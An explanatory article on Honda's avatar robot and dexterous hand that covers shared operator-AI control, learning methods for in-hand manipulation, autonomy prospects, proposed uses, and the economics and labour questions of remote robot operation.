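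The other solution is to let the operator overrule the software. Researchers working on robotic arms for paralysed people adopted this approach early. *Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* describes older systems in which the user selected an object and the robot then completed the task, during which the user could not intervene. The paper's own system kept following the signals from the user's brain throughout the movement, so the user could correct it when it had identified the wrong target. Cai and colleagues likewise propose that an operator should be able to take back control at any time, even from a robot carrying out a routine task by itself.

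### Does the operator still feel in control?

A correct prediction can be unpleasant too. Suppose the hand is at the bottle, *α* is 0.8, and the operator changes their mind and pulls back 10 centimetres. If the software keeps aiming at the bottle, the robot's hand moves back only 2 centimetres and feels stuck. The operator loses what researchers call the sense of agency, the feeling of causing the movement.

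*MIRAGE* (Sun, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of assistance, separately and together. Sixteen people, all in their twenties, used virtual reality to pick up coloured cubes. One kind pulled the gripper towards nearby cubes as if by gravity. The other used the person's gaze, the camera image, the gripper's movement and the cubes' positions to estimate where the person wanted to grasp, then carried out the grasp.

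The intention estimate significantly raised the rate of successful grasps and shortened each attempt. The pull shortened the hand's path but had no significant effect on success. Neither made the work feel significantly less demanding. The comparison favored the intention estimate because, without it, people had to judge the gripper's position from a single viewpoint, and the gripper then went straight down from wherever they had left it. Someone with full control of the descent could have corrected a bad starting position.

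Nine of the sixteen liked the combination best. Three disliked the pull, and one of them said, "I lost my sense of control". This person had started to operate the gripper from further away to escape it, which defeats the purpose of the assistance. Two others said that the estimated position sometimes didn't match what they wanted. They could do little about it because once they gave the command to grasp, the robot stayed in automatic mode until it had finished.

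Sun and colleagues also measured how much each input contributed by removing one at a time. The average error in the estimated position was 15 millimetres with all four inputs. It rose to between 21 and 31 millimetres when they removed an input other than gaze, and to 443 millimetres when they removed gaze. An error that large suggests the network failed to learn the task without gaze, so the figure probably exaggerates how much more gaze contributes than the other inputs. Still, the result is consistent with the Honda studies' finding that gaze is the best single clue.

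Experience seems to affect how operators feel about being helped. In the experiment by Manschitz and colleagues, the robot sometimes paused in front of an object until the software found a workable grasp position, which especially annoyed the more experienced operators. Less experienced ones liked not having to worry about collisions and needing to indicate only roughly how they wanted to grasp something. With six participants, this is little more than an impression, as the researchers acknowledge. But it suggests that the best value of *α* varies between people and should probably fall as an operator improves.

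*A scoping review of gaze and eye tracking-based control methods*, which covers robotic arms for people with disabilities, concludes that users should always feel in control. It bases this on a comparison of different degrees of autonomy in a feeding task. Manschitz and colleagues want operators to be able to switch smoothly between assistance and plain teleoperation, and to see what the software is aiming for. Their headset already does this in part by showing a transparent gripper at the position the operator has asked for, next to the picture of the real one. The distance between the two shows how much the software is intervening. Sun and colleagues, who deliberately gave no such visual cues, think some of the discomfort arose because operators could not see how the assistance worked.

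Honda has broadly the same aim. Yoshiike says in Honda's interview that the robot is "not like a puppet" and can switch between remote control and AI-supported autonomy. Honda hasn't said whether the operator or the software makes the switch, or whether the goggles show which object the AI has selected. It also hasn't published a study of how operators feel about the assistance.

### Who caused the mistake?

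If the robot knocks over a glass next to the bottle, the operator may have aimed badly or the software may have pushed the hand into the glass. A recording of *u*(operator), *u*(software) and *α* for every moment would help an investigator tell which happened, because they could calculate where the hand would have gone without the correction.

Even a replay without the software would not always show who caused an accident, because the operator reacts to the corrected hand on the screen. If the software pulls the hand to the right, the operator pushes left to compensate, and the replay would show the operator steering into whatever is on the left. Operators may also aim less carefully once they are used to being corrected. If the software's confidence then drops below its threshold, it stops correcting them, and a rough aim that was harmless before breaks the glass. Both the operator and the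 designer of the threshold would have contributed to that accident.

Honda's division of the work, in which the operator decides and the AI supports, is reasonable, but it doesn't cover a case where the operator correctly chooses the screwdriver and the AI steers the hand to the bottle. Honda has not said who would be responsible for any damage, or whether the robot keeps a record that could show what went wrong.

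## How much can the robot learn to do by itself?

Honda wants the avatar robot to do some work without an operator guiding every movement. Yoshiike thinks people need to be able both to operate an avatar robot from a distance and to delegate tasks to it. In Honda's interview, Yoshiike describes this as switching between remote control and AI-supported autonomy.

Delegating whole jobs to the robot would help most over long distances. If the robot were on the Moon, an operator could give one command for a job and wait through the signal delay once instead of after every movement.

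Honda has shown little public evidence of autonomy so far. It described its live demonstration in May 2026 as teleoperation, and an operator controlled the hands at CEATEC too, so neither event tested what the robot can do alone. The best example in Honda's introduction to the project is a single movement, in which the robot lets a screwdriver slide in its hand and grasps it again at a different angle. Honda says the robot mastered this "through repeated failures".

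### Learning to regrasp a screwdriver

Honda doesn't name the learning method, but the description fits reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, with a reward for actions that succeed. To use it, an engineer has to define a state, an action and a reward.

The state, *s*, is everything the software can measure at a given moment. For Honda's new hand, it could include 16 joint angles, 24 force and torque readings from the four fingertips and 288 touch readings, or 328 numbers in all. The action, *a*, could be a small change in the angle of each joint. The reward, *r*, is a score given after each action. A simple version adds one point for every degree the screwdriver turns towards the desired angle and subtracts 50 points if the hand drops it.

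The software looks for a policy, a rule that selects an action in each state, with the highest expected total

*G* = *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …,

where *γ* is slightly less than 1, so that early rewards count for a little more than late ones. Imagine two policies for turning the screwdriver by 30 degrees. One loosens the grip a lot and drops the screwdriver 40 per cent of the time. The other moves one finger at a time and drops it 5 per cent of the time. If *γ* is close enough to 1 to ignore, and a dropped screwdriver earns no points for turning, their expected scores are

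0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 50 = −2 and 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 50 = 26.

The careful policy scores much higher. But a badly chosen reward can teach the hand to do nothing. If the engineer raises the penalty for a drop to 1,000 points, even the careful policy scores −21.5, so the best policy is to hold the screwdriver still and score zero.

Many algorithms learn an estimate of *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. It should satisfy

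*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. After each attempt, the software moves its estimate of the left side closer to the right side. When the screwdriver falls, the action just before the fall gets a low value. Over later attempts, the low value spreads back to the moment when a finger let go too early, and the software learns to avoid that.

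Learning this way takes a lot of failures. At ten actions a second, a million actions take about 28 hours of continuous movement. If each attempt lasts five seconds, that is 20,000 attempts, and if the hand drops the screwdriver in a third of them, someone has to pick it up almost 7,000 times. In a simulation, a program can put the screwdriver back instantly and run many copies of the hand at once. Honda doesn't specify how many attempts its robot needed, or whether it made them in simulation or with a real screwdriver.

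### Why does touch matter?

While the screwdriver turns, the fingers hide much of its handle from the cameras. In *Contact Grounded Policy*, the robotics podcast robopapers describes turning an object in the hand as still very challenging, especially with vision alone, because different parts of the hand keep making and losing contact. People depend on touch for this too. *Dexterity from Touch* (2023) mentions research showing that adults become less dexterous when their hands are numbed.

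Even crude touch sensors can help. In *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025), simulated robots learned from joint measurements and contact sensors that registered only touch or no touch. They became better than people at bouncing a ball and rotating Baoding balls, which people roll around in one palm. The contact sensors were especially useful when the object moved separately from the robot. When a finger pushes against something firm, it lags behind its command, and software can detect the lag. A light screwdriver that rolls away from the finger causes almost no lag, but the contact sensor still registers that the touch has ended.

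Skills that rely on touch are harder to transfer from simulation to a real hand, because touch sensors are difficult to simulate. On/off readings are probably easier to reproduce than exact forces. Still, *DexTouch* (2024) trained a policy in simulation to find and handle objects in the dark, then transferred it to a real robot with several fingers.

Honda was working on the same problem at about that time. Its list of papers on the hand includes *Touch-Based Manipulation with Multi-Fingered Robot using Off-policy RL and Temporal Contrastive Learning* by Naoki Morihira, Pranav Deo and colleagues (2024). "Off-policy" means the software can learn from actions its current policy would not choose, including those taken by earlier versions of itself. This is useful when attempts are hard to collect, because the software can reuse all 20,000 of them instead of discarding the old ones.

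Temporal contrastive learning helps the software to make sense of the sensor readings. A neural network turns the readings at time *t* into a short list of numbers, *z*(*t*). Training makes lists from neighbouring moments similar and lists from unrelated moments different. A common way to do this is to minimise

−log [ exp(*z*(*t*)·*z*(*t*+1)) / Σ exp(*z*(*t*)·*z*(*j*)) ],

where the sum runs over the true next moment and a selection of others. The fraction is close to 1 only if *z*(*t*) matches its true successor much better than the rest. To achieve this, the network has to pick up whatever changes smoothly over time, such as the angle of the screwdriver, even though no sensor measures that angle directly. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes a system called R3M that used this kind of learning on video to produce features suitable for many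 robot tasks.

In its list, Honda gives no success rates for the touch-based method and doesn't say whether the team tested it on a simulated or a real hand. The subject is very close to the screwdriver example, but Honda doesn't connect the two.

### Learning from old recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, the robot makes no new attempts. Software uses a fixed set of recordings to look for the best policy it can find. It can overestimate the value of an action that the recordings don't contain. Trying the action on a robot would soon reveal the mistake, but offline software has no way to check.

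Recordings also mix different ways of doing a job. If half of them show the thumb rolling the screwdriver 30 degrees to the left and half show 30 degrees to the right, averaging them gives no roll at all. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Deterministic Policies* (Osa and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by combining several policies, each of which selects one definite action in a given state, so one policy can learn to roll left and another to roll right. Wang, Jin and Montana later had the software identify the separate behaviours in the data and learn only from the one with the best expected result.

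Osa's team, which included Yoshiike, found that the mixture reduced the build-up of errors in the estimate of *Q* and improved results on D4RL, a public collection of recordings. The tasks in D4RL are simulated, so the results don't show how well the method would work on Honda's hand. The method could still be useful to Honda, because several operators controlling the same robot would produce this kind of mixed recording.

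### Practising inside a world model

A world model is software that learns to predict what will happen after an action. In symbols, it learns

*p*(*s*′, *r* | *s*, *a*),

the probability of each next state and reward, given the current state and action. A robot can use these predictions for practice. It records some real or simulated experience, trains the world model on it, and then improves its policy on sequences of events that the world model generates. Errors build up over a long sequence, so the sequences are usually short.

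In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tried to make world models better at capturing small details. The six researchers are from Honda R&D, the University of Tokyo and RIKEN, Japan's large public research institute. They include Akinobu Hayashi, who works on the avatar robot's AI. They started with Dreamer, a method whose world model learns partly by redrawing the camera image from a compact description of the scene. A screw that covers 4 pixels of a 64-by-64 image takes up only 0.1 per cent of the picture, so the software can leave it out and still redraw almost everything correctly.

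R2-Dreamer doesn't redraw the image. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, *e*, and another part of the software computes a second list, *k*, from the world model's description of the scene. If *Cᵢⱼ* is the correlation between entry *i* of one list and entry *j* of the other, training minimises

Σ (1 − *Cᵢᵢ*)² + *α* Σ *Cᵢⱼ*²,

where the second sum covers only pairs with *i* ≠ *j*, and *α* sets its weight. The first sum is smallest when the lists match. The second discourages the software from filling both lists with copies of one easy feature, such as the brightness of the background. Other methods prevent this by shifting the training images at random, but a shift can push a small object out of the picture.

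The team tested R2-Dreamer on three sets of simulated tasks. It performed about as well as leading methods on 20 standard control tasks and on 50 tasks for a robotic arm. It did substantially better on five tasks in which the team had shrunk the important object, for example a ball reduced to one-twelfth its normal size. When the researchers added random shifts to R2-Dreamer, its results on those five tasks got much worse, which supports their explanation.

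Training was also faster. A million steps of one task took 4.4 hours on a single graphics card, compared with 7.0 hours for the team's own version of Dreamer. The paper's headline figure of 1.59 times the speed comes from this comparison. The original developer's more efficient version took 6.6 hours, which reduces the advantage to 1.5 times.

This is still far from an autonomous avatar robot. The software used camera images without touch, learned each task separately and never controlled a four-fingered hand. The researchers also designed the five tasks on which it did best, and they leave moving backgrounds, which are common in factories, for future work. But if a later version works on a real hand, its ability to track a tiny object would be valuable for handling 1.6-millimetre screws.

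### Turning operators into teachers

Reinforcement learning starts with clumsy attempts. Imitation learning avoids most of them by copying a person, and teleoperation produces the necessary recordings as a by-product. At each moment *t*, the robot can store what its sensors measured, *o*(*t*), and the command it carried out, *a*(*t*). Software then looks for the policy *π* that minimises

Σ |*π*(*o*(*t*)) − *a*(*t*)|²

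over all the recordings. In other words, it learns to issue the command that followed when an operator faced similar sensor readings.

The weakness is that small errors add up. If the policy moves the hand 2 millimetres to one side of where an operator would have put it, the next readings differ slightly from those in the recordings. This makes the policy a bit less accurate, and the hand can drift until nothing in the training data resembles its situation. Recordings in which an operator makes a mistake and recovers are valuable because the policy can learn from them how to correct its own errors.

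Another remedy is to make fewer predictions. *Cross-Modal Visuo-Tactile Representation Learning with Action Chunking Transformers for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that predicts a sequence of joint commands at once. At 50 commands a second, a ten-second task requires 500 predictions if each covers one command, but only 10 if each covers a second. The policy also combines touch with finger positions, because the same pattern of contact can mean different things when the fingers are posed differently.

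An avatar robot can do a job and collect training data while it still needs an operator, whereas a robot designed to work alone is useless until its software is ready. Yoshiike expects a similar progression in industry. Honda would begin with tasks that ordinary industrial robots cannot do, then use the data from successful work to develop physical AI.

Other companies have the same idea. Africanews' *From nail hammering to drilling, Japan’s new robots push physical AI forward* (2026) describes a remote-controlled robot that drilled at a Tokyo show in September. Its maker, the Japanese company ugo, designed it partly to collect data for training physical AI.

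Honda's AI assistance complicates the recording. If an operator reaches short of a bottle and the software corrects the movement, a policy that copies the operator will learn to reach short too. Copying the corrected command is better, but where the software produced most of the movement, the new policy mainly learns what Honda's software could already do. The operator's choices, such as when to change grip or which screw to do first, would be the more valuable part of such a recording.

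Operators also cannot demonstrate a delicate touch very well if they feel only vibration. *MimicTouch* (2024) recorded touch directly from a human hand as it inserted parts. This was quicker than teleoperation, and the resulting policy performed significantly better. But a human hand differs from a robot's gripper, so the researchers had to refine the policy on the robot with reinforcement learning. This problem could be smaller for Honda because its robot's hand resembles a human one, though in that case Honda might not need remote operators to collect the data.

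### Has the RIKEN project begun?

Honda planned to start joint research with RIKEN during fiscal 2026, which runs from April 2026 to March 2027. The aim is to speed up development of physical AI that lets robots learn tasks autonomously, according to the Kyodo feature in Japan Today. Honda and RIKEN are already connected through Tatsuya Harada, who worked on *R2-Dreamer* and holds positions at both RIKEN and the University of Tokyo.

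Neither Kyodo nor Honda gives a starting date, and there is no public confirmation that the work has begun. A government programme on the same subject, run by NEDO, a Japanese agency that funds industrial research, may offer a clue. The programme offers up to 10 billion yen over up to five years for robots that use touch to adjust their movements and keep learning as conditions change, according to its briefing for applicants, *触覚‐動作統合に基づく環境適応型フィジカルAIの研究開発 公募説明資料* (2026). Applicants need at least five years' experience of mathematical research on machine learning and a company to help put the results to use.

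RIKEN and Honda would fit that description well, but so would other partnerships, and the briefing doesn't mention either organization. NEDO planned to sign the contract in late August 2026 and to review the work after about two and three years to decide whether it should continue. So even if Honda and RIKEN won the money, their most useful results would probably be several years away.

### How good are autonomous hands in 2026?

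Researchers have made much more progress on walking than on handling objects. Yoshiike says that with today's computing power, even people without a doctorate in robotics can get a robot to learn to walk, but that no such change has happened yet in handling objects. Part of the reason is the data needed. Nakamura points out that people adjust their grip to slipping, softness and angle almost without thinking, and that teaching this to a robot takes large amounts of movement and touch data.

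Several laboratories have nevertheless made robotic hands work alone, as Boston Dynamics did with Atlas and the golf balls. The Contact-Grounded Policy, which robopapers discusses, predicts how a hand with four or five fingers will move and what it will feel next. It then converts these predictions into commands for a controller that yields on contact. The reports on both systems include no success rates, so they don't show how often either would manage an eight-hour shift without help.

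A Japanese humanoid project does give percentages, but they are targets. NEDO's *製造・物流現場の省人化を目的とする、国産双腕二足ヒューマノイド・VLAモデルの研究開発* sets out a plan by the company Atom for a two-armed robot with five-fingered hands. Its software is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements. The plan has two success rates for each stage without explaining the difference between them:

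| Date | Training data | Robots | Target success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2027 | 10,000 hours | 30 | 75% and 60% |
| September 2029 | 150,000 hours | 200 | 90% and 75% |

These targets are modest for the amount of data they require. A single avatar robot used eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would take five years to record 10,000 hours and 75 years to record 150,000. Honda will need a large fleet, data from other sources or methods that learn from much less data.

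### Will autonomy make the operator unnecessary?

Governments and companies are acting as if autonomy will come soon. Japan has a national research goal of creating, by 2050, robots that learn and act by themselves and live alongside people. Kuniyoshi (2026) reports in *目標3「2050年までに、AIとロボットの共進化により、自ら学習・行動し人と共生するロボットを実現」* that the government changed the programme's target after a review found that work on humanoids with generative AI had accelerated, especially in the United States and China. The trials the review mentions include security and stocktaking in factories and warehouses. Both jobs involve more looking than handling, so they provide little evidence of how well robots can use their hands.

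In 2022, Yoshiike gave a more cautious estimate of 10 to 20 years or longer, but that was for robots that move freely among people. Working at a fixed workbench is easier, so a robot hand that does only that could be ready much earlier.

Autonomy doesn't have to be perfect to save labour. If a robot takes a time *T* for each task, fails with probability *q* and then needs an operator for a time *R*, one operator can support at most

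*N* = 1 + *T* / (*qR*)

robots. With one-minute tasks and two-minute rescues, that is 3 robots at a success rate of 75 per cent, 6 at 90 per cent and 51 at 99 per cent. The real numbers would be lower, because several robots will sometimes need help at once. A robot also has to notice that it has failed. NEDO's list of funded projects includes one from SB Intuitions, SoftBank's AI company, that combines software for predicting failures with a system for remote cooperation between people and two-armed robots on production lines.

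Such an arrangement would leave the operator only the cases that the software could not handle, often with an object already slipping from the robot's grip. The work would be harder, and the operator would get less practice than when guiding a hand all day. Honda's AI assistance could therefore become more important, even though people would use it less often.

For rare and dangerous work, the cost of a mistake matters more than the number of robots. If an operator's time costs 50 yen per task and a failure costs 200 yen, letting the robot work alone is cheaper as long as it fails less than a quarter of the time. If a failure wrecks a machine worth a million yen, letting it work alone is cheaper only if it fails less than once in 20,000 attempts. To be 95 per cent confident of that, a company would need about 60,000 attempts in a row without a failure. A factory that tightens the same screw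 every ten seconds could make that many attempts in 21 shifts, but repairs to a broken pump are too rare for a company to reach that number.

The calculation favours operators by assuming that they never make mistakes, when inexperienced ones make many. Autonomous software could also be safer than a person at a movement it has practised thousands of times, such as closing a valve, even during an unusual repair. The strongest reason to keep an operator is to handle the unfamiliar part of the job, where somebody has to work out what is wrong before the robot's hand does anything.

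Autonomy will probably replace operators first in repetitive factory work, where data is plentiful and dropping a part does little harm. Robots will likely need human operators for much longer in medical emergencies and at disaster sites, both of which were in Honda's original plans for the avatar robot.

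## What work is the robot meant for, and when?

Honda proposes four main uses for the avatar robot: equipment maintenance, disaster response, medical emergencies and work in space. The prototype Ubergizmo saw at CEATEC stood still, a short distance from its operator, so all four uses need more than Honda showed there, some much more than others.

### Equipment maintenance

Maintenance is probably the easiest of the four on Earth. The robot wouldn't need legs, because factory staff could wheel it up to a broken machine, or a company could install one permanently beside equipment that often fails. It would need arms that fit behind the machine's panels, and tools and spare parts within reach. If a part were out of reach, the expert operating the robot would still need somebody on site to fetch it.

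The network has to be reliable as well as fast. If the connection fails while the robot is holding up a heavy cover, cutting the power could drop the cover on whatever is below. The software should instead keep the grip and stop everything else until the operator reconnects. Honda's new hand can sustain its maximum force for only 150 seconds, so after a longer interruption the robot might have to put the cover down by itself.

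The simplest way to keep people safe is to keep them out of the robot's reach. A fence would be enough for many repairs, but not if a technician has to stand next to the robot and pass it parts.

The Japanese company Man-Machine Synergy Effectors mounts its robot on an aerial work platform to get it to the job. People wearing virtual-reality goggles move the robot's viewpoint and arms to maintain railway equipment or fell trees, according to Jiji Press' *Cutting-Edge Humanoid Robots on Display at Tokyo Show* (2025). Honda could similarly use a wheeled base, at least where there are no stairs.

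### Disaster sites

A disaster can leave a robot without a flat floor, electricity or a mobile network. The robot has to bring its own power and radio link and cross rubble, so one fixed to the floor would be useless. If the robot falls over, nobody may be able to go in and pick it up. Yoshiike has said that Honda studied ladder climbing and disaster response from around 2013, so the company has some experience to draw on.

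Kawasaki Heavy Industries demonstrated more of this work at the same Tokyo exhibition in December 2025, where its humanoid Kaleido put out a mock fire, moved a fallen 30-kilogram shelf and rescued a toy cat. A technician with a headset and hand controllers operated it for part of the demonstration. Kaleido has thick legs for a firm footing and sensors for avoiding obstacles, according to *Japan robot makers focus on function over form in humanoid machines* (2025). Kawasaki, which has built industrial robots since the 1960s, combined autonomy with remote operation because it knows how complicated human hand movements are and didn't want to wait for better AI.

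Kawasaki also made Kaleido human-sized so that it could use fireproof clothing and equipment made for people. Honda gives much the same reason for its human-sized hand, though a thick fireproof glove would make the hand's touch sensors less useful. Kawasaki staged Kaleido's rescue and chose where to put the fire, the shelf and the cat.

### Medical emergencies

In Honda's medical example, someone collapses in the street and a doctor takes control of a nearby robot until the ambulance arrives. In Honda's interview, Yoshiike says bystanders may panic or lack the confidence to use an automated external defibrillator (AED), which can shock a heart back into a normal rhythm.

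The difficulty is the number of robots needed. A person whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes. A robot moving at walking speed, about 1.4 metres a second, covers 250 metres in three minutes, so it can serve a circle of about 0.2 square kilometres. A city of 100 square kilometres would need at least 500 robots, and many more in practice, because the circles overlap and buildings block direct routes.

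A bystander with an AED and a phone is also a cheap alternative to the robot. The AED analyses the heartbeat automatically and plays spoken instructions, and a doctor can coach the bystander by phone. The bystander is already next to the patient and has two working hands. The robot is worth having only if it does better than a nervous person with good coaching.

This use would also have to meet the strictest safety requirements of the four. The robot would touch a patient in a crowd, where it could fall on a child, as Honda once worried ASIMO might, and regulators would probably treat it as a medical device. This proposal looks further from deployment than Honda's others.

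### Space stations and the Moon

A stationary robot would suit a space station well. Honda's American space team is working with Redwire, a space technology company, to combine Honda's hand with Redwire's robotic arm and experiment locker, as RTTNews' *Honda To Combine With Redwire To Explore Robotic Solutions* (2026) reports. A robot at a locker doesn't have to walk, and engineers can decide in advance where everything goes. It would still have to survive a launch and work in weightlessness, where a clumsy touch can send an object floating away. The partners want to automate experiments and save astronauts' time, so remote operators may have little to do. In October 2026 they were still looking for station developers to discuss the concept with.

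In its press kit, Honda proposes using the robot for construction and maintenance on the Moon. This would be far more demanding, because the robot would have to move around the site in a vacuum and extreme cold. For this work Honda also planned to use fast-reacting torque control, which softens collisions. Yoshiike would let people on Earth use idle robots for fun, such as throwing Moon rocks.

The communication delay between Earth and the Moon makes it slow to guide a robot's every movement, so one option is to put the operator closer and give the robots more independence. In a test that ended in 2025, an astronaut on the International Space Station directed several robots on Earth through relay satellites and could let them work semi-autonomously or fully autonomously. Alin Albu-Schäffer of the German Aerospace Center said the project had met all the technical requirements for controlling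 complex robotic missions on Mars, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ISS robot teaming 'Surface Avatar' test successfully concludes* (2025). His statement concerns control of the robots, which stayed on Earth and did not have to cope with Martian dust or cold.

### Did Honda keep to its timetable?

In September 2021, Honda aimed to begin demonstration testing by the end of March 2024 and to put the avatar robot into practical use in the 2030s. Six months later, when announcing its stand at a Tokyo robot exhibition, Honda (2022) repeated the testing target and said it was looking for partners for the tests.

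Honda does not seem to have announced that the testing took place. On its page for the 2023 Japan Mobility Show, Honda still described the robot as under development. The interview with Yoshiike that Honda updated in April 2026 mentions no field trial or partner.

Honda more likely missed its target date or changed its plans than ran a private test. Companies often try out new technology with a partner without announcing it, but Honda had publicised the target, and a successful trial would have been good news. The 2030s target is still achievable, partly because it gives Honda until the end of 2039.

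Honda has a more definite plan for the new hand, which it intends to sell for manufacturing in the early 2030s, according to Japan Today. It will first run full-scale field tests at its Yorii factory in Saitama, north of Tokyo, where the robot will sort large volumes of parts from subcontractors. Later, the robot could do more complicated work, such as assembling connectors. The article gives no start date for the tests.

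Sorting is a sensible first job. The parts vary enough to make use of the robot's fingers, a dropped part rarely costs much, and Honda can rearrange its own factory if something goes wrong. Honda's chief executive, Toshihiro Mibe, said at the Japan Mobility Show that the company was very far from having humanoids work throughout a factory, according to Río Negro's *Honda prepara sus fábricas para la llegada de los robots*.

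Mibe also expects Honda to start adapting its cars, early in their development, to make automated production easier. A connector redesigned for robots would be easier for the four-fingered hand to fit, but a cheap two-jawed gripper might then manage it too, which could make the hand less necessary.

### A hand or an avatar?

A factory that buys the hand for automation wants to do without an operator. It will probably attach the hand to a robot arm, run it with software and judge it by the cost of each sorted part. Goggles, gloves and intention estimation add nothing if nobody is controlling the hand, so the early 2030s should not be read as the date when people can start using avatar robots.

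An avatar robot's buyer is paying for an expert's presence in another place. This requires arms, cameras, a dependable connection, trained operators and an agreement on who pays when something breaks. Honda might well sell it as a service rather than as a machine. Honda now has a separate web page for the hand, which it says has reached "a practical level", but it doesn't say this about the avatar robot in its introduction to the project.

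The hand could still help Honda develop the avatar robot. Sales to factories would pay for better and cheaper hands, and Honda would learn from failures at Yorii which grasps need a person's help. But the hand could succeed in factories without Honda selling an avatar robot.

### When does remote work pay?

Suppose a repair takes an expert 30 minutes and the machine is two hours away. A visit then takes 2 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.5 hours. If working through the robot is *s* times slower than working by hand, the remote repair takes 0.5*s* hours and saves the expert's time as long as *s* is less than 9. For a job of length *t* and a one-way journey of length *d*, the condition is

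*s* < 1 + 2*d*/*t*.

The longer the job, the less slowdown is acceptable. With the same journey, using the robot for an eight-hour overhaul saves time only if *s* is below 1.5. If the worker is already at the machine, *d* is zero and any slowdown means the job takes longer with the robot.

Failures tighten the limit. If a fraction *p* of remote repairs fail and the expert has to travel after all, the half-hour repair needs

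*s* < 9(1 − *p*),

which is 6.75 if one repair in four fails.

The machine's owner leaves the expert's drive home out of the calculation, because it doesn't keep the machine idle. With a visit, the machine is running again after 2.5 hours, so the remote repair is faster only if *s* is below 5.

The robot itself also costs money. As an illustration, let it cost 5 million yen a year, the expert 6,000 yen an hour and the idle machine 100,000 yen an hour, with no failed repairs:

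| Slowdown | Expert's time saved | Idle time saved | Gain per repair | Repairs a year to cover the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 171,000 yen | 30 |
| 4 times | 2.5 hours | 0.5 hours | 65,000 yen | 77 |
| 6 times | 1.5 hours | −0.5 hours | −41,000 yen | Never |

At a slowdown of 6, the expert still saves an hour and a half, but the factory loses money. The slowdown therefore has to be well below the limit of 9. Few factories have 30 breakdowns a year that need an expert from two hours away, so several kinds of specialist would have to use the robot on several machines. It would also have to be better than a video call in which the expert guides a worker on site.

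In places where a person can't safely go, such as a burning building or a contaminated plant, even a very slow robot may be better than leaving the job undone.

### How do other companies use remote operators?

The most developed example is much more modest than Honda's plans. Since 2022 the Tokyo company Telexistence has put robots in the back rooms of more than 300 FamilyMart and Lawson convenience stores, where they restock the shelves with drinks, according to Human Progress' *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run by Workers in the Philippines*. Employees of another company, Astro Robotics, monitor the robots around the clock from Manila. If a robot drops a can, an operator may put on a headset and use joysticks to recover it.

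Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines* reports that the operators step in about 4 per cent of the time. Both pages draw on an investigation by the news site Rest of World, so they don't confirm each other. NVIDIA, which supplies computing hardware for the robots, said earlier that more than 98 per cent of drinks were restocked without help. The two figures may measure different things, or conditions may have got harder as the robots spread to more shops.

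Telexistence estimates that a busy shop restocks more than 1,000 drinks a day. If the 4 per cent refers to drinks, each shop would have about 40 problems a day. One operator can supervise up to about 50 robots, according to Aruco, a French-language site. Fifty busy shops with one robot each would have a problem every 43 seconds on average, day and night, so one operator could hardly look after that many robots unless most of the shops were quiet.

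The average load is probably lighter. Astro Robotics has about 60 of these workers. If they split the day into three equal shifts, 20 are on duty at a time, with about 15 shops each. At the busy-shop rate, each worker would then get a problem every two and a half minutes.

Telexistence's software does nearly all the work and its operators step in only when it fails, which saves labour, whereas Honda's operator takes part in every grasp. Kawasaki's Kaleido is in between, performing some actions autonomously and others under remote control. However, Kawasaki's result is a single staged rescue, while Telexistence has run its robots in shops for years.

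1X chose a similar mix of software and remote control for its home robot, NEO. When it began taking orders in October 2025, it planned for employees to guide the robot remotely through chores its software couldn't yet do. Customers who accept this help let a stranger see inside their home through the robot's cameras, a privacy problem that hardly arises in the back room of a shop.

### Who gets the work?

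In his keynote at the Tokyo humanoids summit in May 2026, Osaka University roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro argued that avatars could let elderly and disabled people work without commuting, which would help Japan cope with its shrinking workforce. Response (2026) reports that he also proposed a global avatar workforce, in which people in South America and Europe would cover Japan's night shifts during their own daytime. He would begin with on-screen characters in shops and online sales, and move to physical robots once there was a market.

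*Overcoming the Limitations of Humans' Physical Abilities Using Cybernetic Avatars* (2024), from the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funds the research, describes a café in Tokyo where remote "pilots" already wait on customers through robots. In October 2023 the café had 77 pilots, who worked from home or from hospital, according to a JST progress report. In a trial by Ishiguro's own project, one person operated five robots at an elderly person's home in Tokyo and at a care facility and a hospital in Osaka, JST's *CA 協調連携の研究開発* (2023) reports. ATR, a research institute, says the project has also run trials with partners abroad since November 2023.

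The café pilots mainly talk to customers and bring them drinks. With a hand like Honda's, they could also do repairs, laboratory work and cooking. But Honda's gloves rely on the operator's own hand movements, so people with paralysed hands, whom Ishiguro particularly wants to help, would need another way to control the robot's fingers.

Yoshiike is instead thinking of engineers who work with their hands and so can't work from home. In a couple with two careers, one partner may have to give up a job because of the travelling. Working remotely would let these people keep their jobs, presumably at the same salary.

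The operators in Manila earn between $250 and $315 a month, according to Slashdot. Astro Robotics' 2023 advertisement for the job, *VR Operator*, offers 15,000 to 16,000 pesos a month, then about $280, with health insurance and paid training. It requires applicants to work only on site, at an office in Makati, Metro Manila.

Differences in pay also affect whether remote work saves money when no travel is involved. If a shop worker in Tokyo costs $1,300 a month and an operator in Manila costs $315, the operator can take four times as long without the work costing more, excluding the cost of the robot. If software also does 96 per cent of the job, the saving is much larger. So the rule that any slowdown loses money when a worker is already on site holds only if the remote operator earns about as much as that worker.

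Astro Robotics thinks this is good for both countries. Its founder, Juan Paolo Villonco, says in Outsource Accelerator's *Filipinos steer Japan’s robots as AI jobs move offshore* that it is hard to find people in Japan who will stack shelves. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) adds that Filipinos can do the work without moving abroad, and that the company wants to teach them new skills. For someone with a family in Manila, working remotely may well be better than emigrating.

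Japan has been reluctant to expand immigration, and remote operation lets its shops employ workers abroad without bringing them to Japan or paying them Japanese wages. A Filipino who moved to Tokyo to stack shelves in person would be entitled to the Japanese minimum wage.

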